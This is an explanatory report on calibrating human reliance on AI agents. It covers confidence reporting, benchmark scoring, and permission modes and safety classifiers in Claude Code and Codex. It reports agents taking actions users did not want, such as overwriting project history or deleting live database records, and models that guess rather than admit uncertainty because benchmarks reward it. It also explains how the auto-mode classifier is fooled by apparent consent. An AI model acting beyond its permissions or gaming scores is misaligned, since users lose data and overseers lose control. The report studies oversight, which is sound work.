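The accuracy an agent needs depends on the stakes. Rabanser and colleagues say that high-stakes work without supervision requires 99.9% to 99.999%, and they doubt that agents based on language models are on course to reach it. Under the checking rule, 99.9% is enough if an uncaught error costs less than 1,000 times as much as a check, and 99.999% is enough if it costs less than 100,000 times as much. With a $5 check, those limits are $5,000 and $500,000, and 97.5% accuracy is enough for a $200 error. Accuracy may therefore make the other measures redundant for low-stakes, reversible tasks long before it does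 so for work on a company's production database.

A second objection is that consistency isn't always desirable. A brainstorming assistant that produced the same ideas every time would score well on consistency but be of little use. Rabanser and colleagues accept this and suggest that users leave out or reweight the measures that don't fit their purpose.

They also argue that an agent should have to be more reliable the more autonomy it has. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably may be a useful assistant, because a person reviews its work, but is unacceptable if it acts alone. This distinction is reasonable, but it assumes that the person will catch the errors. In the gauge-monitoring experiments, people with other work to do missed most of the failures of a consistently reliable computer. A reviewer is in much the same position when an assistant's confidence doesn't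 indicate where it went wrong.

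## Systems that state their own confidence

A confidence report saves a user work only if it distinguishes the system's good answers from its bad ones and the user acts on the difference. Rabanser and colleagues asked their agents to state their confidence as a number, which is one of three common ways to measure a language model's confidence.

### Three ways to measure confidence

*Token probabilities* are the probabilities a language model gives to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) as it writes. On a multiple-choice question, researchers can read the probability of each letter as the model's confidence in that answer, such as 46% for C. For a short written answer, they can show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true, and read off the probability of "true". Longer answers are harder to interpret because the probabilities also depend on how many ways there are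 to word the same fact. Companies that keep their models private often don't reveal the full probabilities.

*Stated confidence* is a number or phrase the model writes, such as "80%" or "I'm fairly sure". Users can get it from any chatbot, but the model produces it the same way as the rest of its text, so it may not match the token probabilities.

*Agreement* is how often the model gives the same answer when someone repeats the question. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which DeepSeek-V3 was asked for Adam Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong, and the disagreement showed that it was guessing. Checking agreement multiplies the computation needed, and it misses errors that the model makes repeatedly. In another example from the paper, the model was asked how many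 Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK" and answered 2 or 3 in all ten trials, so at least five trials agreed on a wrong answer.

The best method seems to depend on the task. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, cite earlier work in which token probabilities were more accurate than stated confidence. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, found the opposite for agents that had finished long research tasks. Across two models and three sets of questions, discrimination averaged 0.84 for stated confidence, 0.82 for the best measure of agreement among eight runs, and 0.75 for the best measure based on token probabilities. Agreement did better than stated confidence on one set, a collection of expert-level exam questions.

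### Why models rarely answer "I don't know"

Some of a model's answers about facts will always be uncertain. Kalai and colleagues calculate that if 20% of the birthdays in a model's training text appear there only once, the model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after its initial training. Later training could make it answer "I don't know" instead, but they argue that the usual scoring discourages this.

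Most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a chance *p* of being right, guessing scores *p* points on average and abstaining scores none, so the model should always guess. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit at most.

Suppose two models can each reliably answer 70 of 100 questions. The first responds "I don't know" to the other 30. The second guesses all 30 and gets 6 right. The second model scores 76 points and the first scores 70, although the second has given its users 24 wrong answers.

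Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in each question and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. The expected score from guessing is then

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is positive only if *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 50%, each error costs 1 point, so the guessing model drops to 52 points and the candid one keeps its 70.

The threshold has the same form as the break-even point in the checking rule. If a check costs $5 and an error costs $200, leaving a right answer unchecked saves $5, while leaving a wrong one unchecked costs $195 more than checking it. The penalty for a wrong answer is therefore 39 points for every point gained by a right one, which gives a threshold of 97.5%. Kalai and colleagues accept more arbitrary thresholds because real costs vary too much between users for a benchmark to match them.

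The case for changing benchmark scoring rests on theory and a survey of scoring rules. It includes no experiment showing that models trained under the new rules express uncertainty more readily. Benchmarks may also be only part of the cause of overconfident answers. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points to training, where human raters often prefer confident answers to hedged ones. If so, developers would have to change how they reward models as well as how they test them.

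### A display for pilots

McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested a neural network that helped pilots detect and handle icing in flight. Two groups of 15 instructor pilots flew 28 approaches each in a moving simulator. One group knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other saw a continually updated display of the aid's confidence, including how it had changed over time.

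Pilots with the updated display had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice and estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working. Pilots can use a drop in the aid's confidence to judge when to doubt it, which they can't do with an overall reliability figure because it is the same on every approach. The comparison doesn't show whether seeing the history of the aid's confidence helped more than seeing its current value alone, since one group saw both and the other saw neither.

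### Better trust without better decisions

*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) found that a confidence score can improve trust without improving decisions. Seventy-two online workers predicted whether people in 1994 census data earned more than $50,000, using eight details such as age and occupation. After 20 practice trials, they made 40 predictions, each time giving their own answer first and then choosing between it and an AI's. They earned 5 cents for each correct final answer and lost 2 cents for each wrong one.

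Half of the participants saw the AI's confidence, worded as how many times out of ten it was right about similar people. Half saw its prediction before deciding whether to delegate, and the rest did not. The researchers drew equal numbers of cases from five bands of confidence between 50% and 100%.

When people saw the AI's confidence score, they chose the AI much more often when its confidence was above 80%, even if they couldn't see its prediction. Without the score, they chose it about equally often at every confidence level. The score made their trust better calibrated but didn't significantly change their final accuracy.

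The AI was right on 75% of the trials and participants on 65%, and the AI was more accurate in every confidence band. Cases that were hard for the AI were also hard for people. When the AI was confident, people mostly agreed with it already, so the score changed few answers. When it was unsure, their own answers were even less accurate. For example, if the AI has a 55% chance of being right and a person has a 52% chance, a person who overrules the AI because of its low score has understood the score correctly but reduces their chance of being right by 3 percentage points.

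No rule based on confidence alone could have beaten accepting the AI's answer every time. In the checking example, a check finds the error, but here the only check was a second, slightly worse guess. Low confidence is useful when it leads the user to consult something more dependable, such as a source, a test or a colleague who knows different things. Zhang and colleagues told half of the participants that they had a detail the AI lacked, marital status, but this did not significantly change how often they chose the AI. The AI was almost as accurate without that detail (83% against 84% in general tests), so having it gave people little advantage.

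*Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) cites a study in which people were more accurate when a model was presented as more confident than it was. This is plausible where the model is more accurate than its users, because exaggerated confidence makes them defer to it. It would do harm on tasks where users could otherwise have caught the model's mistakes.

### Doubt in words

Chatbots express doubt more often in words than in numbers. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how the phrase introducing an answer affected how often people relied on it.

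| Phrase before the answer | People relied on it |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm pretty certain it's" | 80% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

All the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests about 25 responses per phrase, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. Even so, phrases that a writer might treat as interchangeable can lead readers to behave quite differently. A developer who wants "pretty sure" to mean 80% has to test how readers interpret it.

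Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, tested whether expressions of doubt reduce overreliance. They gave 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and let them consult any source they liked. One group had no AI. The other three saw answers from a fictional AI search engine that was right on half of the questions. One of these three groups saw first-person doubt ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") in half of the answers, another saw impersonal doubt ("There is uncertainty, but it seems...") in half, and the third saw no expressions of doubt.

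People who saw the AI express doubt in the first person had less confidence in its answers, agreed with them less often and got more questions right than people who saw no doubt. They seem to have done better because they relied less on its wrong answers, though they still sometimes relied on it too much. Doubt expressed impersonally had similar but weaker effects, which were not statistically significant.

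In this experiment, Kim and colleagues deliberately attached doubt to right and wrong answers alike, so it carried no information about which answers were right. It helped because the AI was right only about half the time, and almost anything that made people look elsewhere was an improvement. If an AI were right 90% of the time, the same random doubts would fall on nine right answers for every wrong one.

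Steyvers and colleagues tied the wording to the model's token probabilities instead. Their 301 participants read answers with explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o, and estimated how likely each answer was to be right without seeing the model's own confidence. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions, most of which were too difficult for participants to judge on their own, and GPT-4o answered trivia questions.

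In the first experiment, 122 participants read the models' normal explanations. They overestimated the models' accuracy, and their estimates separated right answers from wrong ones less well than the models' token probabilities did. In the second, 179 other participants read explanations with three levels of expressed certainty and three lengths. When the wording matched the model's confidence, participants' estimates were more accurate and separated right answers from wrong ones better.

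The researchers chose questions to cover the whole range of model confidence, so the models were right only 50 to 63% of the time. Readers would probably overestimate a model less on ordinary questions, which it gets right more often. The models are also old, but the experiment is still good evidence that readers can use a model's uncertainty if the text conveys it.

### Explanations, sources and deciding first

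Steyvers and colleagues also found that longer explanations made readers more confident, even when the extra length didn't improve accuracy. Longer answers can therefore lead people to trust a chatbot more than its accuracy justifies.

Several experiments suggest that explanations mainly persuade people, though they are supposed to expose weak reasoning. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Bansal and colleagues (2021) found that explanations can make people accept more recommendations, right and wrong, without improving how well the person and AI perform together. Zhang and colleagues tried charts showing how much each detail had contributed to the AI's income prediction. The charts had no visible effect on calibration, but only nine people saw them.

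*Fostering appropriate reliance on large language models* describes an experiment with 308 people that tested explanations separately from other features of an answer. Explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when the system gave sources or when its explanation was visibly inconsistent. Sources make an answer easier to check, so under the checking rule people should check more. An inconsistency gives the reader a specific reason to doubt an answer. An ordinary explanation may do neither, because a model can write a fluent argument for a false conclusion.

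Designers can also make the user decide before seeing the AI's answer. Zheng and colleagues cite studies, including Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in which designs that encouraged people to deliberate reduced overreliance, although people liked them less. If a company judges designs by users' ratings, the safer one can therefore score worse.

Deciding first suits short judgements such as reading a scan, where the user's first answer takes seconds and a disagreement shows that the case needs a second look. It doesn't suit the economics report, because a user who had to write the report first would have no reason to delegate it. The user could instead write down a few expected findings before opening the agent's report. Deciding first also requires a user whose own answers are good enough to help catch the AI's mistakes. Everyone in the income experiment decided first, but their answers were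 rarely a good reason to overrule the AI.

### Track records by type of task

Without such an aid, some users base their trust on what is at stake. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about false answers from chatbots. Of those who used chatbots, 49% said false answers had not changed their trust, 20% reported a small loss of trust and 31% a large one. About one in nine said they adjusted their trust to the situation. One person trusted an answer completely if a mistake was acceptable, but only 70 to 80% if it had to be right. High stakes are a good reason to check more, but they don't make the answer less likely to be right. This person is adjusting their reliance on the chatbot, and to do that well they also need to know which kinds of question it gets wrong.

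A track record for each type of task could supply this. For example, the scripted assistant was right on 30% of grammar questions, 60% of travel plans and 90% of photographs. If the three types were equally common, a label giving only the success rate for the type of task would have a discrimination of 0.78, higher than GPT-5.5's 0.72 on the airline tasks, even though every grammar question would get the same label. If the success rates were 85%, 90% and 95%, the label's discrimination would drop to 0.62.

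Users can also check an agent's track record before delegating a task, whereas the agent can state its confidence in its finished work only after doing it. But the record goes out of date when an update changes where the agent makes errors.

Gu's delegation cues are a partial version of this idea. They use each model's win rate against other models. A user can't decide from a win rate whether to check an answer, because a model can win by giving the better of two wrong answers. Gu warns that high scores could encourage over-reliance, and proposes showing the model's limitations alongside them. The most useful figure for the checking rule would be the share of past answers of the same type that were wrong, but someone has to check those answers to produce it.

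### Confidence during long tasks

An agent might work for an hour before it delivers anything, so an early warning would be more useful than a low confidence score at the end. Li and colleagues tested whether agents can give one. They ran five models on 646 research questions, eight times each, with up to 80 searches and page visits per run. The agents stated their confidence at every step.

Stated confidence separated successes from failures well at the end of a run, with an average discrimination of 0.85. Halfway through, neither stated confidence nor any measure based on token probabilities exceeded 0.60, and all of them were still below 0.70 when the run was 90% complete.

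Li and colleagues attribute this to the agents often abandoning one line of search for another. On one set of questions, 87% of runs contained at least one such switch, and the average was 8.5 per run. In one example, the agent had to identify a headmaster who taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. Its confidence fell from 70% to 55% over four searches, the last of which combined the clues and led it to the right man. It finished at 95%, but a monitor that halted the agent at 55% would have stopped it just before it succeeded.

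The agents were also badly overconfident. Halfway through, their average confidence was 77%, but only 31% of the runs succeeded.

Li and colleagues tried using the scores to flag likely failures. Across their tests, about 62 runs in 100 failed.

| When the flag applies (confidence below 90%) | Runs flagged per 100 | Failures caught, out of 62 |
|---|---|---|
| Halfway | about 93 | about 60 |
| At the end | about 54 | about 47 |

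These counts are approximate because they combine averages from different models and questions. The halfway flag marks nearly every run, so it is useless. The final flag is much better, but about 15 of the 46 unflagged runs still fail, or one in three, which is far above the break-even rate of 2.5% in the checking example. The final score can help users decide which runs to repeat, but they can't safely leave the rest unchecked.

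Li and colleagues compared two agents. One paused to reflect whenever its confidence dropped. The other finished its run and, if its final confidence was low, started again with the information that its previous answer was probably wrong. The agent that restarted gave more right answers in a similar number of steps.

On command-line tasks, the halfway scores were more informative, with a discrimination of 0.66 to 0.78 for the three models tested. Li and colleagues suggest that the agents changed direction less often on these tasks because their commands altered files, which made earlier steps harder to abandon. A warning is also more useful on such tasks, since a bad command can do damage before the run ends.

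The agents' discrimination at the end was much better than Rabanser and colleagues found on GAIA, but the models and questions differed, so the two results don't contradict each other. One plausible reason for the better discrimination is that many of the research questions are hard to solve but easy to confirm. An agent that finds someone who fits every clue can tell that it has succeeded, whereas most office work has no such test.

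Training may improve early warnings. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) describes a method that scores an agent's confidence at each step against the task's final result. The paper reports that the method made even a weak agent's confidence a reliable early signal. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) instead estimates confidence from the record of a run, including how the agent's certainty changed between steps. The weak halfway scores may therefore reflect the agents' lack of training rather than the difficulty of the task.

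### When to ask instead

A low number warns the user that something may be wrong and leaves them to find it. If the agent is unsure because it lacks a fact that the user knows, a question can remove the doubt altogether. Suppose an agent doesn't know whether a report should cover one country or several. Let *q* be the chance that it guesses wrong, *R* the cost of redoing the work and *a* the cost to the user of answering. It should ask if

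*qR* > *a*.

If answering a question takes $2 worth of the user's time and a wrong guess wastes $50, the agent should ask whenever it has more than a 4% chance of guessing wrong. It should ask before doing the work, and especially before an action it can't undo, for which *R* may be enormous. Asking helps little when the user doesn't know the answer either, as with most of the research questions. A source or a second attempt would help more in those cases.

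An assistant's questions also affect how carefully people read its answers. Zheng and colleagues gave 180 people everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock that someone could install within a week. For half the participants, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences, for example whether they wanted to install the lock themselves. Everyone received three prepared answers, two of which broke a stated requirement. The answers always respected the preferences people had just given.

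People who had answered the assistant's questions felt better understood and were more satisfied. They also spent less time reviewing the answers, asked for fewer changes and accepted more answers unchanged, including faulty ones. They relied on the assistant more, although their general trust in it was no higher. They were most likely to miss errors in the part of the decision the assistant had asked about. For example, people who had been asked about installing the lock were more likely to overlook a missed installation deadline.

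The questions could not prevent these errors, because the researchers had planted them. In ordinary use, a good question will prevent some mistakes, and that benefit may outweigh the loss of attention. But people were poor at finding such errors to begin with. In a pilot study, only six of 21 participants noticed a broken requirement, and one noticed an answer that contradicted its source. An agent that asks questions could therefore list the user's requirements beside its result and show how it met each one, to give the user something specific to check.

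## Permission modes in coding agents

A coding agent works on the programmer's computer, where it can edit files, run programs and publish code. It can do damage long before anyone can check the result. Programmers therefore need some control over its individual actions, which they get by choosing a permission mode. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex both offer several modes and let users switch modes during a task.

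### Claude Code's modes

The table orders Claude Code's main modes, as Anthropic described them in November 2026, by how much the user delegates in each. A shell command is a typed instruction to the operating system that can do almost anything the user could.

| Mode | What Claude may do without asking |
|---|---|
| Plan | Read files, explore the project and write a plan, but not edit the code |
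| Manual | Read files, but not make most edits, run most shell commands or use the network |
| Accept edits | Also create, edit, move and delete files in the working folder |
| Auto | Most things, if an automatic check passes them |
| Bypass permissions | Almost anything, with no check |

When Claude presents a plan, the user can approve it and let the work continue in auto mode, approve it and review each edit, or ask for changes. Users can also write rules for particular commands. A rule that forbids a command applies in every mode.

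These modes can confuse people in the same way that autopilot modes can. In a terminal, pressing Shift+Tab moves to the next mode, but if Claude has just presented a plan, the same keys approve the plan and Claude starts editing. The altitude control on the A320 that crashed at Bangalore similarly had two functions. The mode names can also mislead, since "accept edits" covers deleting files too. Plan mode normally blocks edits until the user approves the plan, but not in a terminal session where bypass mode is available.

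Claude Code used to start in manual mode unless the user chose otherwise, but Anthropic made auto mode the default on most individual and small-team plans from 14 August 2026, and later on every plan. Claude Code shows a notice the first time it starts in auto mode by default, and then displays the current mode in a status bar. A user who misses both may take the absence of prompts to mean that Claude has not tried anything risky.

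### How auto mode decides

Auto mode appeared as a research preview on 24 March 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), and became available to all users in July. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three tiers of action:

- **Harmless actions.** Claude can read and search files without a check, and can do anything that the user's own narrow rules allow.
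- **Edits inside the project.** These also go ahead, because programmers can review them later with version control, software that records every change.
- **Everything else.** Shell commands, web access and changes outside the project go to a classifier, a separate model that allows or blocks each one.

Claude Code's classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision. It first makes a quick yes-or-no judgement that favours blocking. If the result is to block, it checks the action again using step-by-step reasoning. If it still blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for permission.

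In March, Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 ordinary actions from its employees' sessions and on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted.

| Check | Harmless actions blocked | Overreaching actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Quick judgement only | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both steps | 0.4% | 17% |

The second step therefore interrupts less often but misses more overreaching actions. If one action in 1,000 is overreaching, then over 10,000 actions the second step avoids about 810 false blocks and lets through about one more overreaching action. This tradeoff is worthwhile if a false block means Claude has to make one more attempt, but not if the extra miss could delete a production database.

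The 17% comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, it treated a request to "clean up" a proposed change as permission to overwrite the project's history. It also sometimes treated one earlier approval as covering later actions.

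The number of blocked actions is a poor measure of how useful the classifier is. At the software company Gusto, about 10% of sessions since mid-May had included a block, which Anthropic cites as evidence that the classifier is useful. But a classifier that wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions would produce a false block in one in ten sessions of 26 actions, even if Claude never tried anything dangerous.

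Auto mode also suspends any rule the user has set that would allow nearly every command, such as one that allows all Python programs. The rule takes effect again when the user leaves auto mode. A user who switches to manual mode to be more careful can therefore end up with no check on those commands.

### Codex and its sandbox

Codex's modes depend on a *sandbox*, a restricted environment that stops the agent from changing files outside a chosen folder or using the internet. In "Ask for approval" mode, Codex can edit files and run routine commands inside the sandbox, but asks the user before going further. In "Approve for me", also called Auto-review, a second agent answers those requests. "Full access" removes both the sandbox and the approval requests. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* also recommends a read-only mode for people who want to talk through or plan a task without changing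 anything.

| Claude Code | Nearest Codex mode | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Read-only | Claude Code ends the mode by asking the user to approve a plan |
| Manual | None | Codex does not ask about routine edits in its folder |
| Accept edits | Ask for approval | Codex also runs routine commands |
| Auto | Approve for me | Codex sends only requests to leave the sandbox to the reviewer |
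| Bypass permissions | Full access | Little |

OpenAI describes Auto-review as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the sandbox's limits do not change. Claude Code also has an optional sandbox, which users can combine with auto mode.

A sandbox is easier to predict than a classifier. Users can state its limits in a sentence and know in advance which actions it will stop, whereas a classifier's decision depends on how a model interprets the conversation. But a sandbox doesn't check whether the user wants a given action. If an agent deletes the wrong file in its own folder, the deletion is within the sandbox's limits, so nobody reviews it.

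Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, describe what typically happens to 10,000 agent actions at OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stay inside the sandbox and 720 would otherwise interrupt the user. The automated reviewer approves 713 of the 720 and rejects seven. Codex finds a safer alternative for four of the seven and stops to ask about the other three, so the user is interrupted three times instead of 720.

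### Fewer approvals and more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which predates auto mode, reports that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users. A turn is one stretch of work between the user's messages.

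The two trends are compatible because approving and interrupting are different ways to supervise. Users who review each action before it runs can refuse a bad one, so they rarely need to interrupt. Interrupting is the only way to stop Claude when it runs without asking for approval.

That switch probably doesn't explain the whole increase. If sessions are equally long and the interruption rate in each kind of session is fixed, the switch alone could raise interruptions from 5% to 9% of turns only if users interrupted 1% of turns in sessions with manual approval and 21% in sessions without it. A gap that large is unlikely, so experienced users probably also interrupt more often within the same kind of session. Anthropic suggests that they have a better sense of when to step in, and that they may take on harder tasks.

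The comparison groups differ in who the users are as well as in how much experience they have. The study covered accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time of the study had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more willing to delegate from the start.

An interruption is also an imperfect sign of careful supervision. In Anthropic's sample, 32% of interruptions supplied missing context or a correction, but 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help to go on alone. Interruption counts also don't measure what people missed in the turns they let run. Half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, and few people will watch a screen for that long.

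Claude also stopped on its own. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. The most common reason for stopping was to offer a choice between approaches (35%), followed by collecting test results or diagnostic information (21%), clarifying a vague request (13%), asking for missing passwords or access (12%) and seeking approval for an action (11%). A well-calibrated agent would ask more on harder tasks, though Anthropic acknowledges that some of the questions may have been unnecessary or badly timed.

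These figures may no longer describe typical use. Auto mode encourages Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions, so users of the current default probably get fewer. Under the rule for when to ask, that is an improvement only where a wrong guess is easy to correct.

### What a 97% approval rate shows

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% the company reported in March. Anthropic takes this as a sign of approval fatigue, in which users pay less attention as they answer one request after another.

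A high approval rate alone doesn't prove that users are inattentive. If 99% of requests are harmless, a perfectly attentive user approves 99% of them. OpenAI's automatic reviewer, which can't get tired, approved 713 of 720 requests. Measuring attention requires knowing how many of the approved actions the user should have refused.

Anthropic contrasts permission prompts with plans, which users reject 39% of the time. Users often reject a plan to ask for changes, so this rate doesn't measure the same thing as the rejection rate for prompts. Still, the contrast suggests that people's judgement is more useful for reviewing plans than for answering prompts. A plan arrives once, in ordinary language, and concerns what the user wants, whereas a prompt may be the fiftieth of the day and show a line of code whose effects the user would have to work out.

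Users' settings are better evidence that people tire of prompts. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. Trębacz and colleagues found similar rules at OpenAI, where a sizeable minority of users allowed every command beginning with "python". Frequent prompts can therefore protect people less than occasional ones would, because annoyed users turn them off.

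### The planted commands

To measure attention directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. They worked on coding tasks in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving the prompt would not have run that command. Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode.

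The testers blocked 143 of the commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports how many commands only one of the two blocked, and the rest of the table can be calculated from those counts.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If every command had needed approval from both the tester and auto mode, together they would have stopped 943, only six more than auto mode alone. The testers did no better on the commands that auto mode missed, catching 5% of them.

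Testers blocked about 17% of the planted commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. The decline resembles the complacency in the gauge-monitoring experiments. But each tester saw only one planted command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Anthropic doesn't say whether the timing was random, and testers who reached 50 prompts may have clicked through prompts quickly from the start.

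Fatigue also explains only part of the result. Testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands early on, before they had much reason to be tired. Shorter sessions or fewer prompts would not have fixed that. Either the testers could not tell that the commands were dangerous, or they had little reason to care.

The second possibility is the study's main weakness. The participants were working on code that was not their own, a mistake would have had no consequences for them, and they presumably wanted to finish the task. Programmers would probably do better when their own files are at risk. The choice of commands may also have favoured auto mode, because Anthropic designed both the study and the product, and the classifier's rules describe the kind of clearly dangerous command the study used. On the 52 real cases from March, where the danger was in going slightly too far, the classifier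 caught 83%.

Even so, the gap would remain after a large correction, since programmers at work would have to catch six times as many dangerous commands as the testers did to match that 83%. Despite its headline, Anthropic wrote in March that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for people who review every action carefully, and it still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

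A better check can also lead people to delegate more. By these figures, testers missed 86% of dangerous commands and auto mode missed 11%, so the agent would have to attempt almost eight times as many under auto mode for the same number to get through. With the 17% miss rate from March, it would have to attempt about five times as many. Running an agent overnight instead of for ten minutes could account for much of that increase.

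### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared the two modes in real use. It had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to share data. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting records from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

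These are shares of flagged sessions, so they don't show how often harm occurs overall. If the safety systems flagged 100 of every 10,000 manual sessions, about six of the 10,000 would contain a serious harm. If they flagged 300 of every 10,000 auto sessions, about seven would. Serious harm is more common in auto mode if its sessions are flagged more than 2.6 times as often as manual ones, but Anthropic does not report how often either kind is flagged.

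Auto mode was also optional at the time. People who chose it may have been more experienced, which would make it look better than it is, or may have given Claude longer and riskier tasks, which would make it look worse. The same problem affects Anthropic's finding that company users of auto mode complete about 25% more proposed code changes. A fair test would assign the mode at random and count harms in all sessions.

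### Evidence from outside the companies

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, ran a preregistered experiment with 113 people who did not work in software. They supervised an imaginary assistant through a day of 18 actions, such as booking a ride to the airport. Seven, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass, went beyond what the user had asked for.

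| How participants controlled the assistant | Participants | Overreaching actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Approved every action | 34 | 60% |
| An automatic check passed some actions and asked about the rest | 44 | 54% |
| Set their own rules in advance | 35 | 40% |

People asked to approve each action blocked a share more than four times as large as Anthropic's testers did. There were only 18 prompts, each describing an action in plain language, and more than a third of the actions were overreaching, so participants had good reason to stay alert. The actions were also milder than Anthropic's dangerous commands, and some participants may have wanted them. Of those asked to approve each action, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, but only 35% let it permanently delete an old timesheet. The 13.6% figure therefore applies to one kind of prompt and one group of people,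 and a better prompt might raise it considerably.

The automatic check in Yan's experiment, also a Claude model, referred all seven overreaching actions to the user. It failed to protect users because they approved 46% of the actions it referred. Auto mode avoids this by blocking the action and having the agent look for another route. Blocking would have stopped all seven overreaching actions in the experiment, along with three of the 11 actions the task required.

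Letting people set rules in advance was the least effective method. Participants could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, and approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about. Yan added participants to this group after random assignment had ended, so comparisons with this group are less reliable than the comparison between the other two.

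Programmers report the same mix of careful review and automatic approval. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 people who use coding agents and surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they had become less careful over time, and 21% said they approved by default. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". The sample was recruited through professional contacts and social media and may not be typical, but few respondents are likely to have exaggerated their own carelessness.

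The survey supports Anthropic's account of how supervision changes. Sixty-nine percent of respondents interrupt or redirect the agent while it works, and 52% check the result when it has finished. The survey also suggests a use for fixed rules, since 62% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data and 56% would never give it administrator rights. People who are that certain can forbid the action once instead of answering a prompt, and in Claude Code the rule then holds in every mode. Salerno and colleagues advise designers not to treat repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because the approvals may only reflect fatigue.

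Longer-term evidence comes from reviews of finished work. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed pull requests (proposed changes to a shared program) written by AI agents. Across 11,429 reviews in the first seven months of 2025, the approval rate rose from 28% in people's earliest reviews to 42% in their latest, and comments on the code fell by 22%. In the same projects, approval of changes written by people fell during this period, so the reviewers were not simply becoming more lenient.

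Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation, although they acknowledge that the agents' code may have improved. They argue that reviewers who had merely learned to trust good code would have kept inspecting it as closely. But under the checking rule, people should check less as errors become rarer. Reviewers who find fewer faults will also write fewer comments, even if they inspect the code just as closely.

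*Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026), a follow-up on the same data, weakens the case for habituation a little further. It found no significant decline in how varied, informative, specific or actionable the comments were. Settling the question would require knowing how many faulty changes the reviewers approved early on and how many they approved later. Anthropic's planted commands provide that kind of evidence for prompts, but nobody has yet collected it for reviews by people working on their own projects.

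### Auto mode outside coding

On 22 October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans the following week. All the evidence it published comes from Claude Code, and some of it may not apply to other apps.

Auto mode allows edits inside a coding project because version control makes them easy to inspect and undo. Emails and payments have no equivalent safeguard. The classifier also has to judge whether the user has consented, which was its main weakness in March, and everyday requests such as "sort out my trip" are at least as vague as a programmer's. But based on the 60% in Yan's experiment, people without a technical background may be better at judging a prompt about a lounge pass than programmers are at judging a shell command. If so, replacing their approval with an automatic check gains less than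 in coding, and a false block does more harm because it may stop the purchase they asked for.

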